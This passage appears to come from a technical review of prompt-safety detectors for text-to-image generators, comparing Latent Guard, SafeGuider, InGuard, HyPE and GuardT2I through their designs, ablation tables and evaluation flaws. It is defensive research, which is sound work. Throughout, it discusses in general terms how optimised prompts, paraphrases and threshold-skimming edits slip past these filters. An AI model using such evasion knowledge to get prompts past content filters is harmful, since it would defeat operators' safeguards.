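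Held-out test data doesn't reveal a shortcut that is present in both the training and test data. Kale and Vishwanath showed this with a classifier that used only seven numbers about a conversation, such as its length and the position of the moment within it. It scored an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the standard test without using the language model. The equivalent check for CoPro would be a classifier that gets only the length and sentiment of each prompt. If it scored near 0.9, the published scores would be much weaker evidence of concept detection than they appear to be.

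### What the cross-attention adds

To test the effect of the attention, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a plain trained layer that doesn't weight the prompt's words by their relevance to the concept. The AUC on synonyms barely changed, from 0.914 to 0.908, and the plain layer did slightly better on explicit prompts for held-out concepts. The AUC fell clearly only on optimised prompts, from 0.908 to 0.818 for the training concepts and from 0.915 to 0.866 for the held-out ones.

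For synonyms, the safe prompts therefore matter far more than the attention. The plain layer had the same safe prompts to learn from and evidently learned another way to separate them. Optimised prompts may be harder for the plain layer because their 20 tokens found by search spread whatever the encoder treats as "murder" over unfamiliar positions and shift the words that follow. Attention can pick out rows that resemble the concept at any position. This is a guess, but it agrees with the view of Liu and colleagues that attention helps the layer interpret the tokens related to the concept.

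### Heads, width and the number of concepts

Liu and colleagues also trained 16 versions of the layer, with 1, 4, 8 or 16 heads and vectors of 16, 64, 128 or 256 numbers. Besides AUC, they measured how often the concept closest to an unsafe prompt's embedding was the one in its caption. Five of the versions show the pattern.

| Heads | Width | Explicit AUC | Synonym AUC | Optimised AUC | Closest concept is correct |
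|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.971 | 0.914 | 0.910 | 0.831 |
| 1 | 128 | 0.974 | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.874 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.982 | 0.923 | 0.930 | 0.892 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.983 | 0.912 | 0.872 | 0.913 |
| 16 | 128 | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.931 |

The chosen layer has 16 heads and a width of 128, the setting with the best average over the four measures. Its gain over the smallest layer is almost entirely in naming the right concept, where the score rises from 0.831 to 0.931. The smallest layer scores the same on synonyms and 0.002 higher on optimised prompts. An operator who only wants to block prompts could therefore use a much smaller layer, while one who wants to log which concept triggered the block, or to treat concepts differently, has a reason to use the larger one.

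The optimised column gives an idea of the noise, since Liu and colleagues report no spread over repeated training runs. Its scores range from 0.872 to 0.930 over the 16 versions, with no steady trend in either heads or width. Removing attention has an effect of 0.090 on optimised prompts for the training concepts, which is larger than that range and so probably real. The effect for held-out concepts, 0.049, is smaller than the range and could be noise. Differences of 0.01 in any of these tables are too small to interpret. Liu and colleagues also chose the best version by its scores on the test sets, which may slightly inflate those scores.

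The number of training concepts matters more than the size of the layer. Liu and colleagues retrained the layer on subsets of the 578 concepts and tested it on the same six sets.

| Test set | 75 training concepts | 150 | 300 | 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.864 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.985 |
| Synonym | 0.845 | 0.870 | 0.891 | 0.914 |
| Optimised | 0.854 | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.908 |
| Explicit, held-out | 0.884 | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.944 |
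| Synonym, held-out | 0.870 | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.913 |
| Optimised, held-out | 0.882 | 0.911 | 0.927 | 0.915 |

With 75 concepts, the layer is trained on only about one in eight of the concepts behind the first three rows, so these rows also test it mainly on unfamiliar concepts. With safe prompts in its training data, it still reaches 0.845 on synonyms, compared with 0.607 for a layer trained on the full set of concepts without safe prompts.

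Fewer concepts presumably also meant fewer captions, about 4,200 pairs for 75 concepts instead of 32,528. The experiment can't show which shortage did the harm. This matters to an operator because writing more captions for an existing concept is much easier than thinking of new concepts.

### Matching concepts or sorting prompts into two classes

A simpler design would drop the concepts and train the layer to label each prompt "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and colleagues built such a classifier with the same architecture, frozen encoder and explicit CoPro prompts, then tested both designs on prompts from other sources. On Unsafe Diffusion, the concept-matching version classified 79.4% of prompts correctly and the safe/unsafe classifier 73.7%. On I2P, with ordinary photo captions added as harmless examples, the figures were 70.1% and 65.4%.

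Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to their training's emphasis on concepts. This is plausible, because a network trained on two-class labels can use any feature that separates the classes in its training data, and such features may not work on prompts from other sources. Having an anchor for each concept makes it harder to rely on those features, since the layer also has to distinguish "murder" from "fraud". But the advantage is only five or six percentage points, and the classifier's respectable result suggests that much of the performance comes from the paired data, which both designs use.

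### Training cost and other encoders

Training the layer takes little compute. It has 1.3 million parameters, compared with 63 million in CLIP's text encoder. Liu and colleagues trained it for 1,000 steps with 64 concepts each, or about two passes through the training pairs, which took about 30 minutes on a single Nvidia 3090 graphics card. They used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. They released the code and trained weights in September 2024.

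The layer works only with the encoder it was trained on, because other encoders give the same words different vectors. Liu and colleagues therefore retrained it for OpenCLIP ViT-H, the larger encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The AUC on synonyms was 0.892 for the training concepts and 0.868 for the held-out ones, down from 0.914 and 0.913 with the original encoder. On optimised prompts, it fell from 0.908 to 0.871 for the training concepts but rose from 0.915 to 0.940 for the held-out ones. The researchers suggest that OpenCLIP's different training data makes its embeddings slightly less suitable for finding concepts.

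On the project's web page, Liu and colleagues describe the method as compatible with all image generators based on text encoders. The design probably is, with half an hour of retraining. But they tested it on two encoders of the same family, and newer generators such as Qwen-Image encode prompts with a full language model. The language model's richer embeddings could well make the task easier, but the scores above can't be assumed to apply to it.

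### Whether a sense of "unsafe" emerges

In the two-dimensional plot of the explicit test prompts, safe and unsafe prompts are mixed together in CLIP's vectors but clearly separated in the mapping layer's vectors. Liu and colleagues write on the project's page that the two regions "naturally emerge", since the training never used a "safe" or "unsafe" label.

The result is much less surprising given how the loss uses the prompts. In a batch of 64 concepts, each unsafe prompt is the positive for one anchor and a negative for the other 63, while each safe prompt is a negative for all 64. Every training step therefore pushes safe prompts away from every concept in the batch, which leaves them far from all concepts. The loss has no explicit "safe" label, but using safe prompts only as negatives gives the layer the same information.

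The loss doesn't require the unsafe prompts to form a group, however. It pushes a caption about fraud away from "murder" just as it pushes "a man gets kissed" away. Robinson and colleagues proved that, under a related loss with the hardest possible negatives, the ideal arrangement puts each class on a single point and spaces the points as far apart as possible. If this roughly holds for Latent Guard, its prompts should form hundreds of small clusters, one for each concept. A single region shared by murder, fraud and slurs would go beyond that and would be some evidence for a general notion of "unsafe", though it could equally be evidence for a general notion of "grim".

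The way Liu and colleagues made the plot also favours a clean split. The layer gives a prompt a different embedding for each concept, and they plotted the one for the true concept. The plot thus shows "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed" as the layer encodes them when "murder" is the query. A deployed detector does not know the true concept and must try every concept on the list, including hundreds unrelated to the prompt. The plot therefore omits the case that matters most for false alarms, a harmless prompt that lands close to an unrelated concept. The CLIP half of the comparison used no concept, so some of the visible improvement may come from giving the layer the true concept rather than from training it. Plotting an untrained mapping layer with the same true concepts would show how much.

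The plotting technique, t-SNE, adds a further difficulty. It places points in two dimensions so that near neighbours in the original data stay near each other. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that such a plot doesn't always reveal how strongly the data is clustered, because adding the same constant to every squared distance in the data leaves the possible plots unchanged. Suppose points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 2 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to both squared distances gives distances of about 10.05 and 10.20. The groups are then barely separated, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same plot.

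The silhouette score, a measure of separation that reaches 1 for perfectly distinct groups, falls from 0.5 to about 0.015 in this example. Bergam and colleagues proved that a plot with a perfect score can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to zero. The order of the distances stays the same, so the Latent Guard plot is still evidence that safe prompts tend to have safe neighbours, but it is poor evidence of how wide the gap between the groups is.

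The AUC figures are better evidence than the plot because Liu and colleagues computed them by comparing every prompt with the whole list, without giving the detector the true concept. The detector reached an AUC of 0.985 on the explicit prompts shown in the plot, so the separation there is not an artefact of how the plot was drawn. On synonym prompts for the 145 held-out concepts, it reached 0.913, practically the same as for the concepts it had trained on. Safe prompts therefore remain separated from concepts that never served as anchors, at least when those concepts come from the same generator as the training list.

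## Checking a prompt against the list and changing the list

The trained mapping layer measures how close a prompt is to one concept. The detector repeats this measurement for every concept on the blacklist and blocks the prompt if any of them is too close.

### From a prompt to a decision

Before users submit prompts, the operator runs each listed concept through the text encoder and the mapping layer and stores the resulting concept embedding, h_c. When a user submits a prompt, the generator's encoder turns it into a table of embeddings, which the image model needs anyway. The mapping layer then produces a separate prompt embedding for each listed concept, so a list of 578 concepts gives 578 embeddings per prompt.

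The detector compares each of these with the stored embedding of the same concept and keeps the highest similarity:

score(p) = max over all listed c of cos(h_c, h_p(c)).

The filter blocks the prompt if score(p) exceeds the threshold t. Liu and colleagues use cosine distance instead and count a prompt as safe only if its distance from every listed concept is at least γ. The two rules are the same when t = 1 − γ.

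The table applies the rule to three prompts, with invented similarities and a threshold of 0.7.

| Prompt | "murder" | "fraud" | "nudity" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man gets slain | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.14 | block |
| a man gets slapped | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.10 | allow |
| a man gets kissed | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.41 | allow |

One high similarity is enough to block a prompt. The second prompt passes by only 0.04. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to such rules in *Disciplined Diffusion* because an attacker can keep editing a prompt until its similarity drops just below the threshold. Their detector compares a prompt with stored sets of harmful and harmless examples.

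### Running cost

Liu and colleagues timed only the mapping layer, since the generator has to encode the prompt anyway. Checking one prompt against all 578 concepts in a single batch took about 1 millisecond and 13 MB of graphics memory. They also tried lists of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 concepts, split into batches of different sizes. The slowest combination took about 35 milliseconds, while Stable Diffusion takes seconds to generate an image.

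At 1 millisecond per prompt, about seven copies of the layer could check the prompts for OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 2,500 copies of the language model that Liu and colleagues tested.

Checking a prompt takes one comparison per concept, so the work grows linearly with the length of the list. At the rate measured for 578 concepts, a list of 3,000 would take about 5 milliseconds. The 35 milliseconds are probably due to small batches, which use a graphics card inefficiently.

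The layer's keys and values depend only on the prompt, so the detector can compute them once for the whole list. The queries depend only on the concept, so the operator can store them in advance. For each concept, the detector then only has to compute the attention weights, a weighted average, one linear layer and one cosine similarity. As the list grows, false alarms will therefore probably become a problem well before computing power does, because each added concept gives a harmless prompt another chance to exceed the threshold.

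### Adding a concept without retraining

The operator blocks a new concept by encoding its word or phrase once and storing the embedding, and drops a concept by deleting its entry. The mapping layer's weights stay the same in both cases, and Liu and colleagues present this as one of the method's main advantages. One layer could also serve several products with different lists. By contrast, the method in *CGCE* (2025) trains a small classifier on text embeddings for a target concept, which requires new example prompts and a training run.

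Liu and colleagues tested the claim by training the layer on 578 concepts, then replacing the entire list with the 145 held-out ones without changing the weights. The table gives each method's accuracy, which is the share of all prompts, safe and unsafe, that it classified correctly.

| Method | Explicit, training concepts | Synonym, training concepts | Explicit, held-out | Synonym, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
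| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.867 | 0.824 |
| Word filter | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.895 | 0.482 |
| Raw CLIP similarity | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.672 | 0.572 |
| Language model, no list | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.746 | 0.757 |

Latent Guard scores only 0.001 lower on explicit prompts and 0.004 lower on synonyms for concepts it never saw in training than for those it did. On explicit prompts for the held-out concepts, the word filter scores higher than Latent Guard, as expected, since nearly all of those prompts contain the listed word. On synonyms, the word filter does slightly worse than guessing. An operator who adds a concept therefore has good reason to add it to both Latent Guard and the word filter.

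The test was slightly easier than a real addition. Liu and colleagues chose one threshold for all of CoPro using its validation prompts, and some of those prompts were about the held-out concepts. An operator who adds a word in response to an incident has no such prompts. Still, the threshold had to work for the other concepts too, so the advantage was probably small.

### New kinds of concept

The list-swapping tests didn't include concepts outside CoPro's seven categories of harm, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Liu and colleagues give the name of a new US president as an example of why the list needs to be editable, and that name fits none of the seven categories.

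Meng, Peng and colleagues came close to testing such a case in *Concept Corrector* (2025), which compared ways to keep six concepts out of images: nudity, shocking content, birds, couches, and the styles of Van Gogh and Monet. They ran Latent Guard only on the first two because CoPro contains no objects or painting styles, and they called retraining expensive. If the list really accepts any concept, they could have added "bird" to it and run the test without retraining.

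The detector may miss such concepts because training pushed cheerful, safe captions away from every concept. A prompt in which a president waves to a smiling crowd resembles those captions, so the layer may place it far from the president's name even when the name is on the list. One could test this in an afternoon by adding a few harmless nouns and some names of public figures to the list and measuring how often the detector detects them in ordinary captions.

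### What happens when the list gets shorter

Liu and colleagues also kept the trained layer fixed and checked prompts against random subsets of the list. For Unsafe Diffusion and I2P, the full list consisted of the 578 training concepts. The figures are accuracies.

| Share of the list kept | Unsafe Diffusion | I2P with captions | CoPro explicit, training concepts | CoPro explicit, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
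| 100% | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.868 | 0.867 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.629 | 0.861 | 0.809 |
| 25% | 0.560 | 0.596 | 0.849 | 0.740 |
| 10% | 0.548 | 0.561 | 0.810 | 0.620 |

Liu and colleagues take the decline in accuracy as entries are removed as proof that the list governs detection, and therefore that an operator can control detection after training. The results on Unsafe Diffusion fit that reading well. Accuracy falls from 0.794 to 0.600 when half the entries are removed, and is close to chance when only a tenth remain.

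In the same results, the detector largely misses unlisted concepts unless they happen to lie near a listed one. The operator therefore still has to think of each concept to block, such as murder, though not of every way to word it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the listed concepts and that no list can easily include everything.

Part of the decline may come from a threshold that suits the full list but is too high for a short one. A prompt's score is its highest similarity to any concept on the list, and the highest of 58 similarities tends to be lower than the highest of 578. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the threshold, so lowering it might recover some of the lost accuracy.

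### Deleting a concept may not unblock it

The column for the training concepts differs considerably from the others. Removing 90% of the list lowers accuracy by only 0.058, far less than if each entry caught only its own prompts.

With only 10% of the concepts left on the list, the detector still blocked at least 58% of the unsafe prompts about deleted concepts, assuming the prompts are spread evenly over the concepts. Half of CoPro's test prompts are safe and half unsafe, so accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe prompts blocked and the share of safe prompts allowed. At an accuracy of 0.810, the two shares add up to 1.62. Neither can exceed 1, so the detector blocked at least 62% of the unsafe prompts. Only 10 of every 100 unsafe prompts are about a concept still on the list, so at least 52 of the other 90 were blocked. For the held-out concepts, the same calculation gives a minimum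 of only 16%.

This helps an operator whose list has gaps, but it can also keep a concept blocked after its entry is deleted. An operator who deletes "gun" to allow detective-film posters may find that "shooting" and "weapon" still block them. Liu and colleagues measured how much detection suffers when entries are removed, but they didn't check whether harmless prompts about a deleted concept get through. To allow those prompts, an operator would probably have to delete related entries too, or retrain with such prompts as safe examples.

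The remaining entries may catch so much because the list has many near-synonyms, so 58 random entries could still include a neighbour for most of the deleted ones. Or the layer may have learned a general sense of "unsafe", or of "grim", for the concepts in its training data, so that they match almost any entry. Deleting every violent entry and testing on violent prompts would help separate these explanations. If the detector still caught most of those prompts, the list would matter less for subjects in the training data than the design suggests.

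### Prompts from other sources

A detector with a long list can still miss prompts about the concepts on it. In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) ran Latent Guard on several datasets from other researchers. It caught 35% of the unsafe prompts from I2P, 52% of those in NSFW-56k, and 52% of those in ViSU, a collection that pairs safe and unsafe prompts.

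Missing list entries are unlikely to explain why nearly half of the NSFW-56k prompts got through, because those prompts are sexually explicit and sexual content is one of CoPro's seven categories. The threshold may explain part of it, and so may the style of the prompts, since the layer was trained on single sentences of at most 20 words. I2P seems to be hard for any method that sees only the text. Maljkovic and colleagues' own detector, which learns what harmless prompts look like and needs no list, caught 66% of the I2P prompts.

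Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in generated images. They picked the I2P prompts that most strongly led Stable Diffusion 2.1 to produce nudity or shocking content. With no protection, 61.5% of the images from the nudity prompts contained nudity, compared with 37.0% with the released version of Latent Guard. For shocking content, the share fell from 95.0% to 62.5%. Because the prompts were chosen to be difficult, these figures are a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

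### A list compared with a plain classifier

An operator could avoid the coverage problem by replacing the list with a safe/unsafe classifier like the one Liu and colleagues trained for comparison. That classifier scored 0.737 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.654 on I2P with captions, five or six points below list matching.

That lead depends on how complete the list is. With half the entries, list matching scores 0.600 and 0.629, below the classifier on both sets. If accuracy falls linearly between the two measured points, the lead disappears when about 15% of the entries are missing for Unsafe Diffusion, or about a third for I2P. An operator who writes a short list by hand may well be better off with the classifier.

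The classifier needs new examples and a new training run whenever the policy changes. But this layer trains in about half an hour, and CoPro used only about 56 pairs of captions per concept, which a language model can write quickly. The list saves the operator some work, but its greater advantage is probably that a new entry can take effect within seconds in an emergency.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reports less favourable results for Latent Guard. It includes a new test set with the same seven categories, for which a language model proposed about 50 concepts per category and wrote 20 prompts for each. An off-the-shelf text classifier trained on 14,317 Reddit posts had a higher AUC than Latent Guard on the new set (0.764 against 0.693), on I2P (0.775 against 0.616) and even on CoPro (0.807 against 0.744).

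The labels in that test came from a generated image, so a detector was marked wrong for flagging a listed concept that produced a harmless picture. Both methods were scored against the same labels, however. The AUC figures are more doubtful. Latent Guard's AUC and recall are identical to four decimal places on all three datasets, which happens if someone computes the AUC from yes-or-no decisions and averages recall over safe and unsafe prompts. The classifier's two figures differ, so it was probably scored another way. An AUC computed from decisions reflects a single threshold and is usually lower than one computed from the full range of scores. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, and by that measure the two methods tie at 0.720 on the new set. Latent Guard is slightly ahead on CoPro (0.748 to 0.731) and behind on I2P (0.693 to 0.749).

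## Other detectors built on the text encoder

Latent Guard searches a prompt's embeddings for one listed concept at a time. Other detectors use the same kind of embeddings in different ways. Some are ordinary classifiers trained on a single vector that represents the whole prompt. Others model only harmless prompts, turn the embeddings back into readable text, or compare each token with lists of unsafe and safe terms. The designs differ most in what the operator must supply beforehand and in what happens when the policy changes.

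### A classifier on the end-of-text vector

The encoder's table has 77 rows, and a forbidden word can appear in almost any of them. Qi and colleagues avoid searching them all by using only the row for the end-of-text token. Their recogniser, the detection step of SafeGuider, is a three-layer network that turns that row's 768 numbers into one safety score.

This row comes after all the words. CLIP's training compared only this row with the matching picture, which pushed the encoder to store the caption's important content there.

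Qi and colleagues traced this gathering through the 12 layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder. For the prompt "A man holding a red umbrella while walking in the rain", the token attended fairly evenly to all the words in the first six layers, and more to "man", "umbrella" and "walking" in the last six. Over whole datasets, the share of its attention that went to content words rose only slightly, from 81.3% to 82.1% on ordinary captions and from 74.7% to 75.2% on optimised prompts, so the token evidently favours content words from the start.

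It is less clear whether the classifier's input reflects every word in the prompt equally. Qi and colleagues argue that a word's position doesn't weaken its contribution in CLIP, but *STEDiff* finds that early tokens dominate. If *STEDiff* is right, this classifier is especially likely to miss concepts that appear late in the prompt, because it uses only one row of the text encoder's output.

The training data came from existing collections: 9,275 harmless web captions, 8,585 harmful prompts in natural wording and 2,000 optimised prompts. About 80% of these 19,860 prompts served for training and the rest for testing. The network's last step produces a score p between 0 and 1, and a prompt counts as unsafe if p is 0.5 or less. Training minimises

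L = −(1/N₊) Σ ln p − (1/N₋) Σ ln(1 − p),

where the first sum runs over the N₊ harmless prompts and the second over the N₋ harmful ones. A harmless prompt with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to its sum, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the training. Qi and colleagues write that this loss encourages varied scores among the harmful prompts. But it is ordinary cross-entropy with equal weight for the two groups, and no term in it rewards variety.

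Latent Guard was trained only on captions that contain the exact listed word, while this network's training data includes rewordings. The network also has no list, so it can catch a harmful prompt about a concept nobody listed if the concept resembles something in the training data. It rarely blocked ordinary captions, stopping 0.70% of the web captions held out for testing and 0.15% of a set of photo descriptions. The web captions include a few difficult cases, such as a medical training simulation for gunshot wounds, but most are unrelated to any forbidden subject.

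As with the clusters in these vectors, part of the network's success may come from the harmless and harmful prompts having different sources. The network still worked on collections it had not trained on, so it is unlikely to be detecting only the source. But those tests also compared photo descriptions with prompts written for image generators, so source differences could still explain part of the result. CoPro's paired prompts would be a better test.

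The classifier adds almost no running time. One prompt took 64.98 seconds without it and 65.02 seconds with it, and much of that 0.04-second difference is probably measurement noise. Adapting it to another generator takes more work. FLUX.1 has two encoders, CLIP and the larger T5-XXL. Qi and colleagues reused the trained network for CLIP, but for T5 they had to shrink the vectors from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and train again.

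They also suggest a shortcut for new generators, running CLIP separately just for the check. The detector and the image model then no longer work from the same vectors, which was a main attraction of the approach. CLIP could encode a euphemism by its literal meaning while the generator's own encoder captures its intended meaning.

### Averaging the vectors of a large encoder

The encoders of many current generators are language models, which never learned to match a single row with a picture. The prompt classifier in *InGuard* therefore uses the average of all the rows:

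ē = Σ mᵢeᵢ / Σ mᵢ,

where eᵢ is the row for token i, and mᵢ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. In a prompt of 200 tokens, one forbidden word supplies only 1/200 of this average directly. That is less of a handicap than it seems, because other rows also carry information about the word, and the classifier can learn which small changes in the average matter. Very long prompts with one short forbidden detail remain the natural weak spot.

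The average goes into a small network with shared first layers and three outputs, or heads. One head grades sexual content and another grades violence and gore, both from 0 to 5. The third gives a code for copyrighted characters. Separate heads let an operator set a separate limit for each category. On the sexual scale, ordinary swimwear is level 2, lingerie is level 3 and full nudity is level 5. A clothing shop could allow up to level 3 and block everything above. The uneven gore scale is harder to use this way, because no single limit blocks stabbings while allowing dark atmospheres.

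The third head comes closest to identifying a specific concept. Codes 1 to 5 stand for Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob. Code 6 covers their companions, such as Patrick Star, and code 7 covers other copyrighted characters, such as Batman. The head gives one code per prompt, so it can't identify both characters in a scene with Elsa and SpongeBob. The benchmark also includes harmless look-alikes, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears" for Doraemon, which test whether a classifier responds to the character or only to a similar description.

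The Alibaba team compared this classifier with two small external classifiers, mE5 and mBERT, which encode the prompt themselves. In the table, accuracy is the share of prompts given exactly the right level or code, and false alarms are the share of harmless prompts flagged. The sizes for the embedding classifiers exclude the generator's encoder, which runs regardless of the classifier.

| Classifier | Added parameters | Sexual content | Gore | Characters | False alarms |
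|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 181.8 million | 89.2% | 92.6% | 96.1% | 13.1% |
| mE5 | 282.0 million | 90.7% | 93.7% | 97.2% | 8.0% |
| On Z-Image-Turbo's encoder | 5.8 million | 93.0% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| On Qwen-Image-2512's encoder | 6.8 million | 93.2% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 5.0% |
| On HunyuanImage-2.1's encoders | 6.8 million | 93.6% | 95.6% | 98.4% | 4.9% |
| On FLUX.2 Klein 9B's encoder | 15.8 million | 93.8% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 4.9% |
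| On InternVL-U's encoder | 7.4 million | 93.2% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 3.8% |

On sexual content and gore, the embedding classifiers make roughly a quarter to a third fewer mistakes than mE5 while adding only a small fraction as many parameters. Encoder size matters little within this group. Z-Image-Turbo's encoder has 4 billion parameters and FLUX.2 Klein 9B's has 8 billion, but the classifiers built on them differ by less than one point in accuracy on sexual content.

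The gap is smaller for recall. The embedding classifiers flagged 95.1% to 98.8% of the risky prompts, depending on the generator, one to three points more than mE5. These figures apparently count only prompts that produced unsafe images, since mE5's recall also changes with the generator even though its input text is the same each time.

This is good evidence that reusing the generator's encoder beats adding a compact one. The comparison doesn't include a large language model, so it isn't evidence against using one as an external check. The same pipeline produced the training and test prompts, and the same model labeled them, so no classifier in the table was tested on an unfamiliar style of writing.

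To control a sixth character, an operator would need new example prompts and another training run for each generator it uses. The prompts should be easy to make, since the team had a language model write its characters into harmless prompts.

### A boundary around harmless prompts

A classifier can recognise only the kinds of harm shown in its training examples. Maljkovic and colleagues try to avoid this limit with HyPE, a detector that models harmless prompts and flags any prompt that doesn't fit that model. It uses hyperbolic space, where the available room grows much faster with distance than on a flat surface. A circle with a radius of 5 has a circumference of about 31 on a flat surface and about 466 in the standard hyperbolic plane.

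This suits tree-like data, where the number of branches multiplies with each step away from the trunk. An encoder can place general concepts near the centre and have enough room further out for the more specific ones.

To calculate with such a space, Maljkovic and colleagues give each point one more coordinate than the space has dimensions. For a space with the standard curvature, the extra coordinate is x₀ = √(1 + |x|²), where |x| is the length of the vector formed by the other coordinates. The distance from the origin is then

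d = arccosh(x₀).

If |x| is 3.63, then x₀ is about 3.76 and the point lies at a distance of 2. HyPE computes this distance d for a prompt's embedding and flags the prompt if d exceeds a radius R, whatever the embedding's direction.

R is the only number that HyPE learns. Training picks the R that minimises

½R² + (1/(nν)) Σ max(0, dᵢ − R),

where n is the number of harmless training prompts and dᵢ is the distance of the i-th prompt from the origin. The first term favours a small radius. The second adds a penalty for each harmless prompt left outside, which grows with the distance between the prompt and the boundary. The constant ν sets the balance between the two terms.

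When the loss is at its minimum, the share of training prompts outside the boundary equals ν × R. Increasing R slightly raises the first term at a rate of R and lowers the second at a rate of 1/(nν) for every prompt outside, and these effects cancel at the minimum. Maljkovic and colleagues set ν to 0.0325, so if R were 1, about 3% of the harmless training prompts would lie outside.

The paper explains ν the opposite way, with a high value enclosing all the training prompts, but its experiments agree with the formula. As ν rose towards 1, the radius shrank until the detector flagged most harmless prompts. The chosen value gave the best results on a validation set that included harmful prompts, so choosing ν did involve examples of what to block.

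The encoder depends on such examples much more. A rule that ignores direction can work only if the encoder already puts harmful prompts further from the origin than harmless ones. HyPE uses an encoder called HySAC, which its developers trained on matched pairs of safe and unsafe images and captions to create this kind of arrangement, so the radius only marks where the harmless group ends.

Maljkovic and colleagues also fitted a flat-space version of the boundary to ordinary CLIP vectors. Its recall was 0.96, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.66. The printed precision is 0.08, which is impossible with that recall on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. The F1 score implies a precision of about 0.50, so the boundary also flagged roughly 95% of the harmless prompts. With HySAC, HyPE reached 0.98 on precision, recall and F1.

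Modelling only harmless prompts therefore fails on ordinary CLIP vectors. Comparing HySAC with CLIP doesn't show whether hyperbolic geometry is necessary, because the two differ in both geometry and safety training. Testing a flat-space encoder trained on the same pairs as HySAC, with the same kind of boundary, would separate the two effects.

HySAC is also harder to deploy because it isn't the encoder that Stable Diffusion came with. If an operator swaps it in, the image model receives vectors it never trained on. Maljkovic and colleagues compared the two encoders' outputs on a similarity scale where 1 means the same structure, and found a score of 0.91 over all rows and 0.78 over the rows that hold the words. Running HySAC alongside the original encoder leaves the pictures unchanged, but it adds a model, and the detector no longer checks the vectors that steer the image.

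HyPE has no blacklist, so an operator cannot add or remove individual concepts. An operator might want to forbid pictures of a particular politician, but a harmless sentence containing the politician's name presumably lies well inside the radius within which HyPE allows prompts. Shrinking the radius enough to exclude that sentence would also block many other prompts.

Maljkovic and colleagues' detector doesn't name a concept either, but they can estimate how much each word contributes to its output. They score each token's embedding with a technique called integrated gradients, then add up the scores for each word. The highest-scoring word was usually explicit, but the top two sometimes included harmless words such as "legs" or "woman". Their system uses these words to repair the prompt, and a moderator could also use them to review a refusal.

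### Translating the embeddings back into words

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to reconstruct a prompt from its embedding, then checks the reconstruction. If an optimised prompt looks like gibberish but has the embedding of an explicit sentence, the reconstruction should resemble that sentence. The reconstruction also gives a moderator a full sentence to read.

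They started from an existing language model with 24 transformer blocks and added cross-attention layers to bring in the embedding. For training, they ran 10 million captions of web images through Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which paired each caption with its embedding without anyone having to label captions as safe or unsafe. They left the captions unfiltered because a model that had never been trained on explicit language could not write it in a reconstruction.

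The model learns to predict each token of the caption from the embedding and the true tokens before it. Its loss is

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | y₀, …, yₜ₋₁; e),

where yₜ is the token at position t, y₀ is a start marker and e is the embedding. Suppose the caption is "a man gets murdered" and the model gives the four correct words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. They add 0.11, 0.22, 0.11 and 1.20 to the loss. The first three words are fairly easy to guess from ordinary English. Only the embedding can reveal that the last word is "murdered", so training pushes the model to use the embedding for exactly the words that matter most to a filter.

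The detector runs two checks on the reconstruction of each submitted prompt. The first looks for words from an editable list, which had 25 entries in the experiments. The second uses a separate, ready-made model to score how similar the reconstruction is to the user's prompt, and treats a low score as a sign of an attack. The prompt "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat." was reconstructed unchanged and scored 1.00. In the published examples, the reconstructions of optimised prompts were explicit sentences that scored 0.10 or less.

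*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, groups GuardT2I with POSI, which trains a small language model to rewrite harmful prompts as safe ones. POSI sends the rewritten prompt to the image model in place of the original, whereas GuardT2I uses the text it generates only to decide whether to reject the prompt.

Yang and colleagues tested each check alone on I2P, whose human-written prompts often avoid explicit words. The word list reached an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, and the similarity check reached 0.92. Together they reached 0.93. A longer list might do better, as 25 words can hardly cover I2P's seven kinds of harm. With the current list, though, most prompts refused on such a test are blocked because two texts don't match, so the readable sentence the operator gets often doesn't contain the reason for the refusal.

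The mismatch test suits optimised prompts, whose wording and embedding disagree, but it is less useful against fluent paraphrases. If a user types "a man whose life a rival has just ended" and the model reconstructs the prompt faithfully, the similarity is high and no listed word appears, so the prompt passes. In one published failure of this kind, the model reconstructed a request for a news photo of Donald Trump in jail almost intact, with a similarity of 0.74, and the detector let it through. Yang and colleagues suggest adding his name to the list.

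The high score on I2P may be partly due to style. Many I2P prompts are strings of artist names and lighting terms, while the language model was trained on captions, so it may reconstruct such prompts badly whether or not they are harmful. Testing the detector on harmless art prompts in the same style would show whether this is so.

The reconstruction sometimes appears to fail on innocent text. A request for an image with the words "malayalam and kavithakali" (Malayalam is a language of southern India) came back garbled, with a similarity of 0.69, and the detector blocked it. Yang and colleagues consider this less harmful because Stable Diffusion can hardly depict such terms, but users who are repeatedly refused for writing about their own language may disagree. GuardT2I also blocked 23% of ordinary photo captions in a test by Maljkovic and colleagues and 48% in one by Qi and colleagues.

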